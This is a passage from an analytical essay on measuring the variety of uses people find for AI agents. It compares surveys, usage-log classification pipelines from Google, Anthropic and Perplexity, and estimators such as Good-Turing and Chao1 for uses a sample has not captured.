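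The survey method may also explain some of the differences between countries. Reported rates range from 1.5% in South Korea to 7.3% in Sweden. The two highest rates, in Sweden and the UK, came from telephone interviews, while the lower rates in Finland, Japan, South Korea and the United States came from online questionnaires.

Researchers could copy most of this for agents. An interviewer could go through a person's life one area at a time, covering money, health, travel, clubs and the children's school, and give examples of unusual uses. People would describe each use they remembered, and the researchers would check that an agent had actually done something. The researchers should drop the rule that excludes anything already available to buy, because an agent's work can be valuable even if another product could have done it.

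This would be expensive, since the second interviews in Vienna took 35 minutes on average. Examples could also influence what people report by reminding them only of uses like those on the poster. De Jong and von Hippel (2023) mention gathering evidence from the web as a newer method in *Household innovation*. For agents, this could mean searching forums where people describe what they have set up, but the people who post there are probably unusually keen.

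### Diaries and the last use

Researchers can also reduce forgetting by asking about a shorter period. In a time diary, a person lists everything they did during one day, in order. Diaries can include uses that nobody would think to put on a checklist. But a use that comes up once every 28 days will appear, on average, in only one of 28 one-day diaries, so researchers need a great many of them. Diaries also record how people spend their own time, so they may miss an agent that compares insurance policies while its owner cooks dinner, unless the researchers ask about it.

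An easier method is to ask only about each person's last use of an agent. Researchers can ask what the agent did, how long the task would have taken the person without it, and whether they would have done the task at all. Von Hippel and colleagues similarly asked about time and money only for each person's most recent innovation, because they expected people to remember it best.

People asked about their last use of an agent tend to name a frequent one. In the earlier example, each person saves 20 minutes a week on a shared use and 20 minutes on each of five private uses. If each use comes up once a week, five out of six people will name a private use, which matches the 83% of time saved that comes from private uses. But suppose the shared use comes up every day and saves just under three minutes each time. Then only 5 of every 12 last uses, or 42%, will be private, although private uses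 still account for 83% of the time saved.

To correct for this, researchers can ask people how many minutes their last use saved. Among 12 typical answers, the seven shared uses save a total of 20 minutes and the five private uses save 100, so private uses again account for 83% of the time saved. In a real survey, researchers would also have to give more weight to people who use agents more often, because each person names only one use.

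Asking people what they last used an agent for is probably the best simple way to test the long-tail claim. It doesn't require a list of uses, and people don't have to remember much. But it doesn't show how many different uses each person has, and people may still leave out a use that seems too trivial.

### Asking about amount and benefit

Surveys often measure use in broad ranges. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, 35% said they used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Hours of use are a poor measure for agents, though, because an agent can work for an hour after its user spends a minute giving it instructions.

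Questions about benefit are often even less precise. Among adults who reported AI use in their household, 42.3% said it had made them more productive. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality, while 27% said they had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. These percentages don't measure the size of the gains, since someone who saves five minutes a month can report a gain in speed as truthfully as someone who saves five hours a week.

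Asking people how much time agents save them in total would cover every use. But to answer accurately, they would have to remember each use, estimate the time it saved, subtract the time they spent explaining the task and checking the result, and add up the differences. Most will probably guess, and the total is harder to work out for someone whose savings come from thirty small jobs than for someone who uses an agent only for programming.

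The saving from one recent use is easier to estimate than the total from many uses. Researchers can also ask what the person would have done without the agent. If the person would not have done the task at all, researchers need another measure of benefit, such as what the person would pay for the result.

### Uses that people don't admit

Some people remember a use but don't report it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure they gave for their peers was about 90%. Imas told the Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that students most commonly reported using AI zero to one days a week themselves, while their median answer for peers was four to five.

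The researchers think the main cause is social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. When they told another group of undergraduates about the gap and asked them to explain it, the students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. Imas believes the true figure is close to 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure without data on what students actually do.

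Students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that AI is very visible on campus, and that students often overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily or take drugs. Asking students to explain the gap can't settle the question, because they don't know how much their peers use AI.

The wording may also explain some of the gap. The Hechinger Report says 90% of students said they believed the average student uses AI. If 60% of students do use it, the average student is a user, and everyone could truthfully say so. The answers about frequency don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a real discrepancy, but they don't show whether students are wrong about themselves or about others.

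A list experiment asks people about themselves rather than their peers, but nobody has to admit to a sensitive activity. Researchers give half of the respondents a list of harmless activities, and the other half the same list with the sensitive one added. Everyone says only how many of the activities they have done. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who have done the sensitive one. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as students admitted when asked directly.

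That is stronger evidence that people hide some uses, but cheating is much more shameful than having an agent book a train. *The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that indirect methods sometimes confuse people or make a subject seem more sensitive.

At work, the bias may now be toward overreporting. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Outside work, people may be less willing to mention using an agent for help with debts or an embarrassing illness, though these could be some of its most valuable uses.

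### Linking answers to logs

A company that provides agents can compare what people report with what they do. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users, and it linked their answers to usage data from mid-May to early June. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents.

Managers made up 23% of these respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for work other than managing. A manager who asks for a database query looks like a programmer in the logs, so a researcher with only the logs might conclude that managers hardly use Claude. Some of the gap could also be due to managers being more willing to answer surveys.

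Linking can therefore correct mistakes about who is doing a task and about how often people use Claude, which they may misremember or be reluctant to admit. It can't correct for who chose to take part. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of American jobs, and only 12% were women. Weighting could adjust for these differences, but respondents may also be more enthusiastic than other users in the same occupation.

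Excluding people with fewer than five sessions makes the data less noisy, but it removes many of those who have only one or two small uses. Sampling can also miss the rare uses of heavy users. If a use makes up 1% of someone's sessions, a random sample of 20 sessions has only an 18% chance of including it. The logs also don't cover what respondents do with other companies' agents.

Even when survey answers are linked to usage logs, the benefits people describe are still self-reported, because the logs don't show how long the work would have taken without Claude. A provider could get closer to a measurement by showing respondents one of their own sessions, chosen at random, and asking what they would have done without Claude. Unlike a question about their last use, this would also cover uses they had forgotten or thought too trivial to mention.

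## Classifying usage logs

Providers can't publish usage logs because the logs record what people typed. To report what percentage of requests were about travel, for example, a provider needs software that removes personal details, works out what each request was for, and assigns it to a category in a taxonomy, a fixed list of uses. This process can miss small personal uses or put them under a label that doesn't show what was unusual about them.

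*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. It analyses 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, split roughly equally between the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search and the Gemini API, which developers use to build Gemini into their own software. Most of these interactions are chat, but a provider would need similar steps to classify requests to an agent.

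### One request in Google's pipeline

Suppose the choir's treasurer pastes a list of invoices and recent bank payments into the Gemini app and asks it to match them and draft a reminder to a member called Tom.

Software first removes personal data, including contact details, financial records and health information, and replaces the account's identifier with a random one. A classifier then decides whether the request is work, which Google defines as a task done in the course of active employment. Job hunting and studying don't count, and preparing invoices as an unpaid treasurer wouldn't either. On an artificial test set with equal numbers of work and non-work requests, the classifier labeled 93.7% of requests correctly. Google sorts work and non-work requests into different taxonomies, so mistakes at this step carry through to the published results.

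Next, a Gemini model summarises the conversation, and the pipeline discards the full text. The summary covers only what later steps need, so the treasurer's request might become "matching payments to invoices for a community group".

Other software converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries have similar numbers. The software links each summary to others close to it and keeps merging the closest groups into larger clusters. How far the merging goes depends on settings such as the target cluster size. The treasurer's summary may end up in the same cluster as one about a person checking which flatmates have paid the rent. Gemini writes a title and description for the cluster from a sample of its summaries, which may not include the treasurer's.

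Google discards every cluster with fewer than ten different users. Gemini assigns each remaining cluster to an official category by choosing a broad heading and then narrower ones beneath it. For work, the categories are the 18,797 job tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. For everything else, they are the 456 activities in the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend their days. Gemini has to choose from these lists. The choir's invoices might end up under volunteering or household finances, depending on whether the cluster's description still mentions a community group.

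Google weights the results by country and product because it took samples of similar size from products with very different numbers of users. It also omits any breakdown with fewer than ten users, such as one occupation in one country.

Gemini loses a lot of detail when it assigns clusters to official categories. The pipeline kept 550,407 clusters. Each has at least ten interactions and the average is 27, so more than four fifths have fewer than 100. Google found use in only about 4,000 job tasks and 300 household activities, so the average category combines more than 100 clusters.

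### Deleted uses and pooled uses

The ten-user rule suppresses categories with too few users. This helps prevent a published category from describing an identifiable person, but it can also remove the idiosyncratic uses that the long-tail claim is about.

Google sampled more than 5 million interactions from each of the three products and kept 14.65 million in total, so it lost at least 2.3% of them. The true share could be much higher, depending on how far each sample exceeded 5 million.

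The threshold also excludes some uses with far more than ten users, because it applies only to users in the sample. The Gemini app has over 900 million monthly users. If each of them had just one conversation during the fortnight, a sample of 5 million would include about one conversation in 180. A use would then need about 1,800 users to average ten in the sample. A use with 500 users worldwide would probably fall below the threshold unless the software merged it with a similar one.

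Merging can keep rare uses from being deleted, but it can also make many different uses look like one popular use. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 requests in a log ask for recipes, and the other 1,000 come from 1,000 people who each have a different kind of paperwork. If the software puts each paperwork request in its own cluster, Google deletes all of those clusters, and recipes make up 100% of the published total. If the software pools them as "household paperwork", recipes make up 90% and paperwork 10%. The 10% is correct, but the published total doesn't show that it covers 1,000 different uses.

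The claim that logs miss the tail is only partly right, because a log that pools rare uses can still measure how much people use AI for them. It could also measure how much time they save, if researchers estimate the saving for each conversation before clustering. But it can't show whether the people in a cluster have the same need, which one well-designed app could meet, or 1,000 different needs. If rare uses are deleted instead of pooled, the log loses information about both how much people use AI for them and how varied they are.

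### How accurate the labels are

Iscenko and colleagues tested the pipeline in three ways. They had Gemini write 18,801 artificial requests, each based on a known category, and checked whether the pipeline assigned each request to that category. They also asked three people to sort real clusters into the broader categories. Where at least two of the three agreed, the pipeline had chosen the same category 82% to 85% of the time. They also had three people judge whether the pipeline's labels, including the most detailed ones, were reasonable.

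| Taxonomy level | Number of categories | Exact match on artificial requests | Labels judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad household activity | 17 | 73% | 98% |
| Detailed household activity | 456 | 24% | 92% |
| Broad occupational group | 23 | 72% | 96% |
| Specific job task | 18,797 | 23% | 86% |

The exact-match rate understates the quality of the detailed labels, because some categories differ in ways that a conversation rarely reveals. For example, the time-use survey has separate codes for arts and crafts with a child from one's own household and with a child from another household. Merging pairs like these, and merging the many travel categories, raises the exact-match rate for detailed household activities from 24% to 32%.

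These tests reveal little about rare uses, however. In the artificial test, a cluster's label counts as correct if it matches the most common category among the cluster's requests. The people who sorted clusters or judged labels saw only a summary of each cluster, and a label counted as reasonable if it fitted "most of the activities" in the cluster, or came close enough. If 60 requests in a cluster are about household bills and 40 are about 40 other things, the label "household bills" would probably pass all three tests. The artificial test also couldn't show what happens to a request that fits no category on the official lists, because every request in it started from one of those categories.

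Errors can also make the tail look larger than it is. If a million people each ask for a recipe and the pipeline mislabels 0.1% of the requests as an activity nobody uses AI for, that activity appears to have 1,000 users. Iscenko and colleagues prefer to report whether a task appears in the data at all, because exact counts are more sensitive to mislabelling. This is sensible for common tasks, but a rare task may appear only because a few clusters were mislabelled.

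### Checking labels against the clock

We can check some labels against what we already know about daily life. Anthropic's earlier reports relied on single weeks of Claude conversations, but it now samples them continuously, and its June 2026 report includes hourly patterns. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. People ask for news at 7 a.m. and for sleep advice around 5 a.m., while business correspondence peaks slightly at 10 to 11 a.m. Conversations about starting a business are most common at weekends, when job applications are less common.

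Conversations labeled "recipe" in Anthropic's data peak before dinner. Random labels wouldn't produce that peak, so it is good evidence that these conversations are usually about recipes. A survey would have trouble getting the same result because it relies on memory, and few people could say how often or at what hour they ask Claude about something like sleep.

This check works for tasks that many people do at a predictable time of day. It wouldn't work for the choir's invoices, which the treasurer might do on any free evening.

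### How Comet's "Other" category shrank

Perplexity built its own taxonomy for requests to Comet's agent. Yang and colleagues took a random sample of requests, grouped them by meaning with clustering software, and summarised each group. They then merged, split and trimmed the groups by hand. Whenever a large share of requests fell under "Other", they clustered those requests again to find and add missing categories.

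In the final version, 3.4% of requests fit none of the six topics and another 0.7% fit a topic but none of its subtopics, so about 4.1% were unclassified. On a test set of 1,000 requests with known labels, the classifier matched the topic label 89% of the time, the subtopic label 83% and the task label 81%.

That is far higher than ATLAS's 23% for job tasks, but the figures aren't comparable. Comet's classifier chooses among 90 tasks, most of which describe simple actions such as "Search/filter emails" or "Create/edit documents". A classifier is more likely to be right with categories this broad, but we learn less about the use from a correct label. The choir's invoices would probably count as editing a spreadsheet, along with thousands of other people's budgets and guest lists.

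For the same reason, a small "Other" category isn't evidence of a small tail. The researchers kept revising the taxonomy until few requests were left over, so the 4.1% mostly reflects how thoroughly they revised it. A single broad category, such as "Doing things on websites", would have reduced "Other" to almost nothing.

The websites that Comet's agent visited give some idea of the variety within a label. The five most common sites account for 97% of requests about music but only 28% of requests about managing accounts, which are spread over a very wide range of sites. Some of these account requests may be unusual, but requests on different sites can also be similar, since changing a password is much the same job on any site.

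A fixed taxonomy can also hide new uses. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that work tasks on Claude had become more diverse, but that almost all of them had appeared in its earlier data. The tasks come from O*NET, so a task can only count as new if it is an existing O*NET entry that had not appeared in the earlier data. If an accountant invented a new way to check invoices with Claude, the classifier would file it under an old task. The finding therefore doesn't show that people had stopped finding new uses.

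### Who is missing from the logs

Yang and colleagues excluded business and government accounts, people who had deleted their accounts or weren't logged in, and everyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training. They also left out requests made in incognito mode and all phone use, since they studied only the desktop browser.

These exclusions could bias the results in either direction. Leaving out business accounts makes personal uses look more important than they are. But people probably switch to incognito mode for debts, illnesses and other private matters, so leaving out those chats could hide personal uses that surveys are also likely to miss.

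Comet uses a classifier to decide whether a request needs the agent. In tests, it missed 10% of the requests that did, and these would not appear as agent use. The researchers also dropped requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or another application. They say such cases were rare, but jobs that combine several applications, such as finding invoices in email and entering them in a spreadsheet, could be among the more useful things an agent does.

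ATLAS excludes enterprise use, Google's Workspace office software and the content of paid API requests. It also drops requests of fewer than ten tokens and leaves out file attachments. If the treasurer attached the invoices and typed "Sort these by date", the request would be too short to include.

No provider's logs cover an agent that runs entirely on its user's own computer, because the requests never reach a provider. When people turn to different companies' products for the same use, the records of that use are split between separate logs, and suppression thresholds are more likely to delete it. Suppose 24 people share a use, with eight at each of three providers. If each provider deletes uses with fewer than ten users, all three delete this one, although it has more than twice the required number in total.

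### Counting tools instead of requests

Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by looking at what developers publish. *How are AI agents used?* covers programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Each program, called a server, gives an agent one or more tools, such as tools for reading and editing a calendar.

These records are public, include tools that work with many companies' agents, and can reveal a use early. For example, a developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude in April 2025 and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

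But the study's filters remove much of what a user with unusual needs might build. An initial search found 73,338 possible servers. The study discarded duplicates, entries that weren't servers or didn't clearly describe their tools, and servers with no stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A program that somebody wrote for one choir and never advertised would probably have no stars, and it might not be public.

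When software grouped the remaining servers by topic, it left 25% ungrouped. This is six times Comet's unclassified share, mostly because the methods differed. The software needed roughly 60 similar servers to form a group and could leave servers out, whereas Perplexity's researchers revised their categories to leave out as little as possible. The 25% may include many unusual uses, as well as common ones with unusual descriptions.

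Data on use are even more limited, with download figures available for only 3,854 of the servers, or 20%. The download figures also seem to overrepresent programmers. Software and IT tools make up 90% of these downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a directory that counts how often agents connect to its servers.

Tool records may become less informative as agents improve. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study, and a download of one doesn't show what it will be used for. Agents also help write tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. According to the study, counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start writing tools whenever they need them and never publish them.

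### Comparing chat logs with a survey

In an August 2026 paper for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher tested how well logs match what workers report. They used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. Workers gave their occupation, saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for it, and reported which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for.

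The economists compared the answers with published data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, using the same 332 categories for all four sources. They left out ATLAS because Google hasn't published its task-level data.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activity | Editing written materials | Designing computer systems or applications | Gathering information | Directing an organisation's operations |
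| Its share of AI use | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% | 4.1% |
| Correlation with survey shares | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 | |
| Correlation with survey rankings | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 | |

The logs also differ from one another. The correlations between their activity shares range from only 0.08 to 0.38, though the correlations between their activity rankings are much higher (0.62 to 0.69). A few very large categories cause most of the discrepancies. In each comparison between a log and the survey, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference.

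Editing is the clearest example. It makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT use but 0.1% of AI use in the survey, because only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists editing as an activity. Many more people edit as part of other work. When a lawyer corrects a contract, for example, O*NET counts this as preparing legal documents. A classifier that has only the conversation, and not the user's occupation, labels it as editing. The opposite happens with directing an organisation's operations, which is the largest activity in the survey but at most 0.2% of use in any of the logs. These users' requests presumably appear under other kinds of work, as with the managers in Anthropic's survey.

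Bick and colleagues show that the two sources would differ even if every label were right. An activity's share of chats is

share = (w × a × n) ÷ C

where w is how much of this activity there is in the economy, a is the proportion of it for which people use AI, n is the number of chats that each instance takes, and C is the total number of chats. The survey's shares depend on w and a, but not on n.

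Suppose 25 workers use AI to edit reports and 25 use it to plan budgets. If each editor needs 12 chats and each planner needs three, the log contains 300 chats about editing and 75 about budgets. Editing then makes up 80% of the log but 50% of the AI use in a survey of these workers, and both figures are correct. Shares of a log also depend on the unit counted, which is a single message in OpenAI's data and a whole conversation in Anthropic's.

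When the economists combined the 332 activities into nine broader categories, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.56 for Claude, but only to 0.20 for Copilot. Confusion between similar activities therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The products may also attract different kinds of workers, and the usage data and the survey cover different periods. Anthropic released the Claude data in March 2025, five months before the survey first asked about specific activities.

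The survey is also an imperfect standard. It covers only ten activities per worker, so it misses unusual ones. It also lists similar work under different names in different occupations, which makes AI use look more varied. The ten largest activities make up 22% of use in the survey and between 46% and 61% in the logs, but this gap is weak evidence of a long tail because much of it comes from differences in naming.

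Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities, such as writing or analysing data, because a classifier can recognise these without information about the user's job. That would probably make the labels more accurate, but it would be a poor way to look for a long tail, for the same reason that "writing or editing" is a poor entry on a survey's list of uses. The same use will tend to look more concentrated when it is sorted by activity than when it is sorted by purpose.

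## Estimating how much use lies outside the common categories

A simple way to summarise a usage log is to add up the shares of its ten most common tasks. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the top ten made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, in November 2025. Anthropic reported that this share had fallen to 19% by February 2026. Yang and colleagues put the top-ten share at 55% for Comet's agent.

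These figures don't show that people use Claude for a much wider variety of things than Comet's agent, or that about four fifths of Claude's use belongs to the long tail.

### How the number of categories changes the top-ten share

Yang and colleagues sorted requests into 90 tasks, while Anthropic used O*NET's list of almost 19,000. The ten most common tasks will usually account for a larger share of requests when the list is shorter.

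Suppose that use follows the power law described earlier for book sales, with b equal to 1, so that use number r has a share proportional to 1/r. With N categories, this gives

top-ten share = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

The numerator is 2.93 in both cases. The denominator is 5.08 for 90 categories and 10.43 for 19,000, so the top ten categories account for 58% of use on the short list and 28% on the long one. Use looks about twice as concentrated on the short list, even though it follows the same pattern on both.

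In Comet's own figures, the largest categories account for a smaller share of requests when the categories are narrower. The two largest of its six topics account for 57% of requests, the two largest of its 25 subtopics for 22%, and the two largest of its 90 tasks for at most 16%.

The 55% figure also counts some requests more than once, because Yang and colleagues gave many requests several task labels and the figure is the sum of the ten tasks' separate shares. For example, at least 61% of requests about research involved two of the top ten tasks, since 85% involved summarising information and 76% involved searching for it. Each request has only one subtopic, so adding up subtopics avoids this double counting and shows that at most 44% of requests involved any of the ten tasks. The top ten made up about 40% of all task labels, a measure closer to how Anthropic counts.

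| | Categories | Top-ten share if use follows 1/r | Actual top-ten share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet's agent, July to October 2025 | 90 | 58% | about 40% of labels |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | about 19,000 | 28% | 24% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | about 19,000 | 28% | 19% |

Relative to the 1/r pattern, use of Comet's agent and of Claude.ai in February was about equally concentrated, since each top ten had a little over two thirds of the share that the pattern predicts. This comparison is rough because Perplexity's researchers merged and split their categories by hand, but it removes most of the reason to think that people use Comet's agent for a narrower range of things than Claude.ai.

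### Why Claude's top-ten share fell

The ten most common uses made up 21% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 and 24% that November, then fell to 19% within three months. More varied use of Claude may explain part of the drop, but Anthropic attributes much of it to other causes.

One reason the Claude.ai chat log may look more varied is that programmers were moving to Claude Code, whose use appears in Anthropic's API log instead. Their switch makes the chat log look more varied even if they do nothing new. In the API log, the share of use made up by the ten most common tasks rose slightly over the same period, from 32% to 33%. It might have risen further if Claude Code didn't split each job into smaller calls, which Anthropic's classifier labels as separate tasks.

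The mix of users also changed. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. O*NET lists only work tasks, so it is a poor guide to how varied these personal conversations were.

Not everything outside the top ten tasks is part of a long tail. Appel and colleagues found over 3,000 different tasks in the November data. Those outside the top ten made up 76% of conversations, so each averaged about one conversation in 4,000. In a sample of a million conversations, that would be about 250 per task, too many to call the average task idiosyncratic.

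### Estimating the share of requests in unseen uses

A log is usually a sample, so some uses will be missing from it. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species in a forest, and statisticians have developed methods for estimating what a sample has missed.

Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 requests to an agent and sorts them into 600 distinct uses. Of these, 450 appear once, 80 appear twice and 70 appear more often. What share of the next requests will be for a use that isn't among the 600?

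The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this with one division:

share of further requests in unseen uses ≈ uses seen once ÷ requests = 450 ÷ 1,000 = 45%

This works because a new request is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the sample of 1,000. The removed request has a 45% chance of being for a use that doesn't appear among the other 999, since 450 uses were seen only once. A new request therefore also has about a 45% chance of being for an unseen use. With a sample of this size, random error is about four percentage points in either direction.

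The estimate covers only the share of use that this sample missed, so it leaves out rare uses that did appear in the sample. If the researcher read a million requests instead, the unseen share would be much smaller, because many rare uses would have appeared at least once, even though they would still be rare.

### Estimating the number of uses

Chao1, an estimator that Anne Chao proposed in 1984, estimates how many uses there are in total:

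number of uses ≥ uses seen + (uses seen once)² ÷ (2 × uses seen twice)

In the example, this is 600 + 450² ÷ 160, or about 1,866. The sample is therefore missing at least 1,266 uses. Together, these make up 45% of further requests, so each accounts for at most about one request in 2,800 on average.

The formula estimates the number of unseen uses from the numbers seen once and twice. Suppose every use is equally rare and appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of uses seen zero times, once and twice should then be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. In the example, λ is 2 × 80 ÷ 450, or about 0.36, and dividing 450 by the unrounded λ gives 1,266 unseen uses. If some uses are rarer than others, the true number is higher, which is why Chao1 gives a minimum. There could be a million further uses, each so rare that a sample of 1,000 would almost never include it.

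The Good-Turing figure is the better one to report for judging how useful agents are. It estimates a share of requests, which a sample can measure fairly well even if the number of uses is impossible to determine.

### What the estimators assume

Both methods assume that requests are independent random draws from the same population, but requests in a usage log often aren't. If the choir's treasurer sends six messages about the same invoices, that use no longer counts as one seen only once, so both methods will tend to underestimate what is missing. Researchers can avoid this by taking one random request from each user, or by surveying people about their last use of an agent and applying Good-Turing to the answers.

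The estimate also covers only the people and period sampled. A sample from two weeks in April, for example, doesn't include what people ask for in December.

Researchers must calculate the Good-Turing estimate before they remove rare uses to protect privacy. Google deletes every cluster with fewer than ten users, so its finished dataset contains no cluster that appears only once. The estimate of the unseen share from those clusters would be 0%, however many uses Google had deleted. A provider could count the uses seen once and those seen twice inside its own systems and publish only the two totals, which would identify nobody.

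The hardest assumption to meet is that researchers can tell whether two requests are for the same use. The estimated unseen share will be close to zero if they sort requests into Comet's 90 tasks, because a large sample will include every task, but 100% if they treat every request as unique. People often disagree even about broad labels. When two or three annotators labelled 1,000 Comet requests, they disagreed about the main topic or subtopic of 370, though Yang and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in the quality of the annotators' work.

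There is therefore no single correct figure for the share of unseen uses. Researchers can still compare two groups of requests, such as personal and work requests, if they take samples of the same size and describe the uses in equal detail.

### How label errors invent rare uses

Suppose 1,000 requests cover 20 uses, each appearing about 50 times. With perfect labels, Good-Turing gives an unseen share of 0% and Chao1 gives 20 uses. Now suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of the requests, choosing each wrong label at random from a list of thousands. Two get the same wrong label, and the other 48 each get a label that appears nowhere else.

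The 5% error rate has brought the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share to 4.8% and the Chao1 estimate of the number of uses to 1,221, although there are only 20. Chao1 is much more sensitive to these errors because it squares the number of uses seen once.

Real classifiers make many more errors than this at the finest level of detail, but their errors aren't random. When Iscenko and colleagues tested Google's classifier on artificial requests, it mostly confused similar categories. For example, it confused management with business and finance two to three times as often as category sizes would predict. Errors like these inflate the estimates less, because assigning a request to an already common category doesn't create a new rare use. A classifier that forces unusual requests into familiar categories can even make the estimates too low.

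Running a classifier again would catch some of the errors. Yang and colleagues ran theirs three times on the same requests, and even when the topic and subtopic matched between two runs, the task labels were the same only 88% of the time. It is more reliable to have people read every request whose use appears only once. At four minutes per request, the time Google allowed its annotators for each cluster, one person would need 30 hours to read 450 requests.

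### The same totals from different people

The total number of requests for each use can't show whether uses are idiosyncratic, even if every request is labelled perfectly. Suppose a hundred people each make 100 requests. They might all do the same hundred things once each, or each person might do one thing a hundred times that nobody else does. In both cases, the log contains 10,000 requests, with 1% for each of the 100 uses and 10% for the top ten combined.

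Ecologists have a measure that tells the two versions apart. They use it to find out whether a region has many species because each site has many, or because different sites have different ones. The first step is to work out the effective number of uses, which is the number of equally common uses that would be just as varied as the real mixture:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

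A hundred equally common uses have an effective number of 100. If one use accounts for half of all requests and 50 others for 1% each, the effective number is only 3.9, because the most common use dominates the calculation.

The second step is to divide the effective number for the whole population by the average effective number per user. This average is calculated by summing the squared shares for each user, averaging those sums across users, and then taking the reciprocal. The table shows the result for both imaginary groups and for the earlier example of ten people who each have one shared use and five private ones, assuming each use comes up equally often.

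| | Effective uses, whole population | Effective uses per user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who all do the same 100 things | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 people who each do one different thing | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Ten people with one shared and five private uses each | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The ratio is 1 when everyone has the same mixture of uses, and reaches its maximum, the number of users, when no two people have a use in common. For the ten people, the ratio is 4, although 83% of their time savings come from private uses, because squaring the shares gives extra weight to the use they have in common. A version based on entropy gives more weight to rare uses, and its ratio is 6.8. It would be sensible to report both when testing the long-tail claim.

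The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two requests drawn at random are for the same use. The ratio is therefore how many times more likely two requests are to match if they come from the same person than if they are drawn from the whole population.

### What data the ratio needs

To calculate the ratio, researchers need only the date of each request, a detailed label for its use, and a random code for each user that links requests from the same person.

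Researchers also need more than one request per person. Suppose each of the hundred people who do the same things makes a single request, chosen at random. Everyone then appears to have one use, and the ratio comes out at about 50 instead of 1. To solve this problem, researchers can draw two requests from each user, see how often they match, and compare that rate with the rate for pairs drawn from different users. The two requests should be weeks apart, because people often send several messages about one job.

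Perplexity has suitable data. Yang and colleagues labelled every agent request that 100,000 users made over three and a half months, but they haven't published this ratio. Google's finished dataset describes clusters of conversations, so Google would have to calculate the ratio at an earlier stage.

A high ratio could reflect differences between large groups, so it wouldn't prove that uses are idiosyncratic. If half of an agent's users are students who only do coursework and half are programmers who only write code, the ratio is 2, even though nobody's use is idiosyncratic. Researchers could check for this by calculating the ratio within each occupation.

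The published Comet figures allow a rough estimate of how much occupation matters. They show how requests divide among six topics for each of 15 occupational groups, including students. When the groups are weighted by their share of requests, two requests from the same group have a 26.2% chance of being about the same topic, compared with 24.0% for any two requests, a ratio of 1.09. This ratio may be too high, because Perplexity inferred people's occupations from their requests, which would tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. Most of the variety in topics is therefore within occupations. But six topics are far too few to show whether two accountants who both ask for help with "productivity" want the same thing.

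Anthropic's data also suggest that groups of users differ. The top ten tasks made up 20.7% of conversations for people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 22.2% for newer users, but only 19% for all users together. If all three figures come from the same sample, the two groups must have somewhat different top tens, because otherwise the overall figure would lie between the other two. Long-standing users also had slightly more varied uses as a group, but the figures don't show whether each of them had more uses.

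### Use across the activities of daily life

The best evidence that people use AI for many different things outside work comes from Google. Iscenko and colleagues matched about 10 million conversations with the Gemini app and AI Mode to the categories of the American Time Use Survey. They found conversations in 74% of the categories, and those categories account for about 98% of Americans' waking time.

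This counts against the idea that people have found only a handful of uses for AI, though most of the conversations are chats rather than requests to agents. But the 98% figure is the share of people's time spent on activities for which someone has used AI, however rarely. Watching television counts in full if a few people asked Gemini what to watch. Eating and drinking also count in full, although their share of conversations is about one-eighteenth of their share of people's time.

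An activity is also included if it has just one cluster of ten users, even if that cluster is mislabelled. The threshold can cause errors in the other direction too, because the missing 26% of categories are mostly rare activities that take up only about 2% of people's time.

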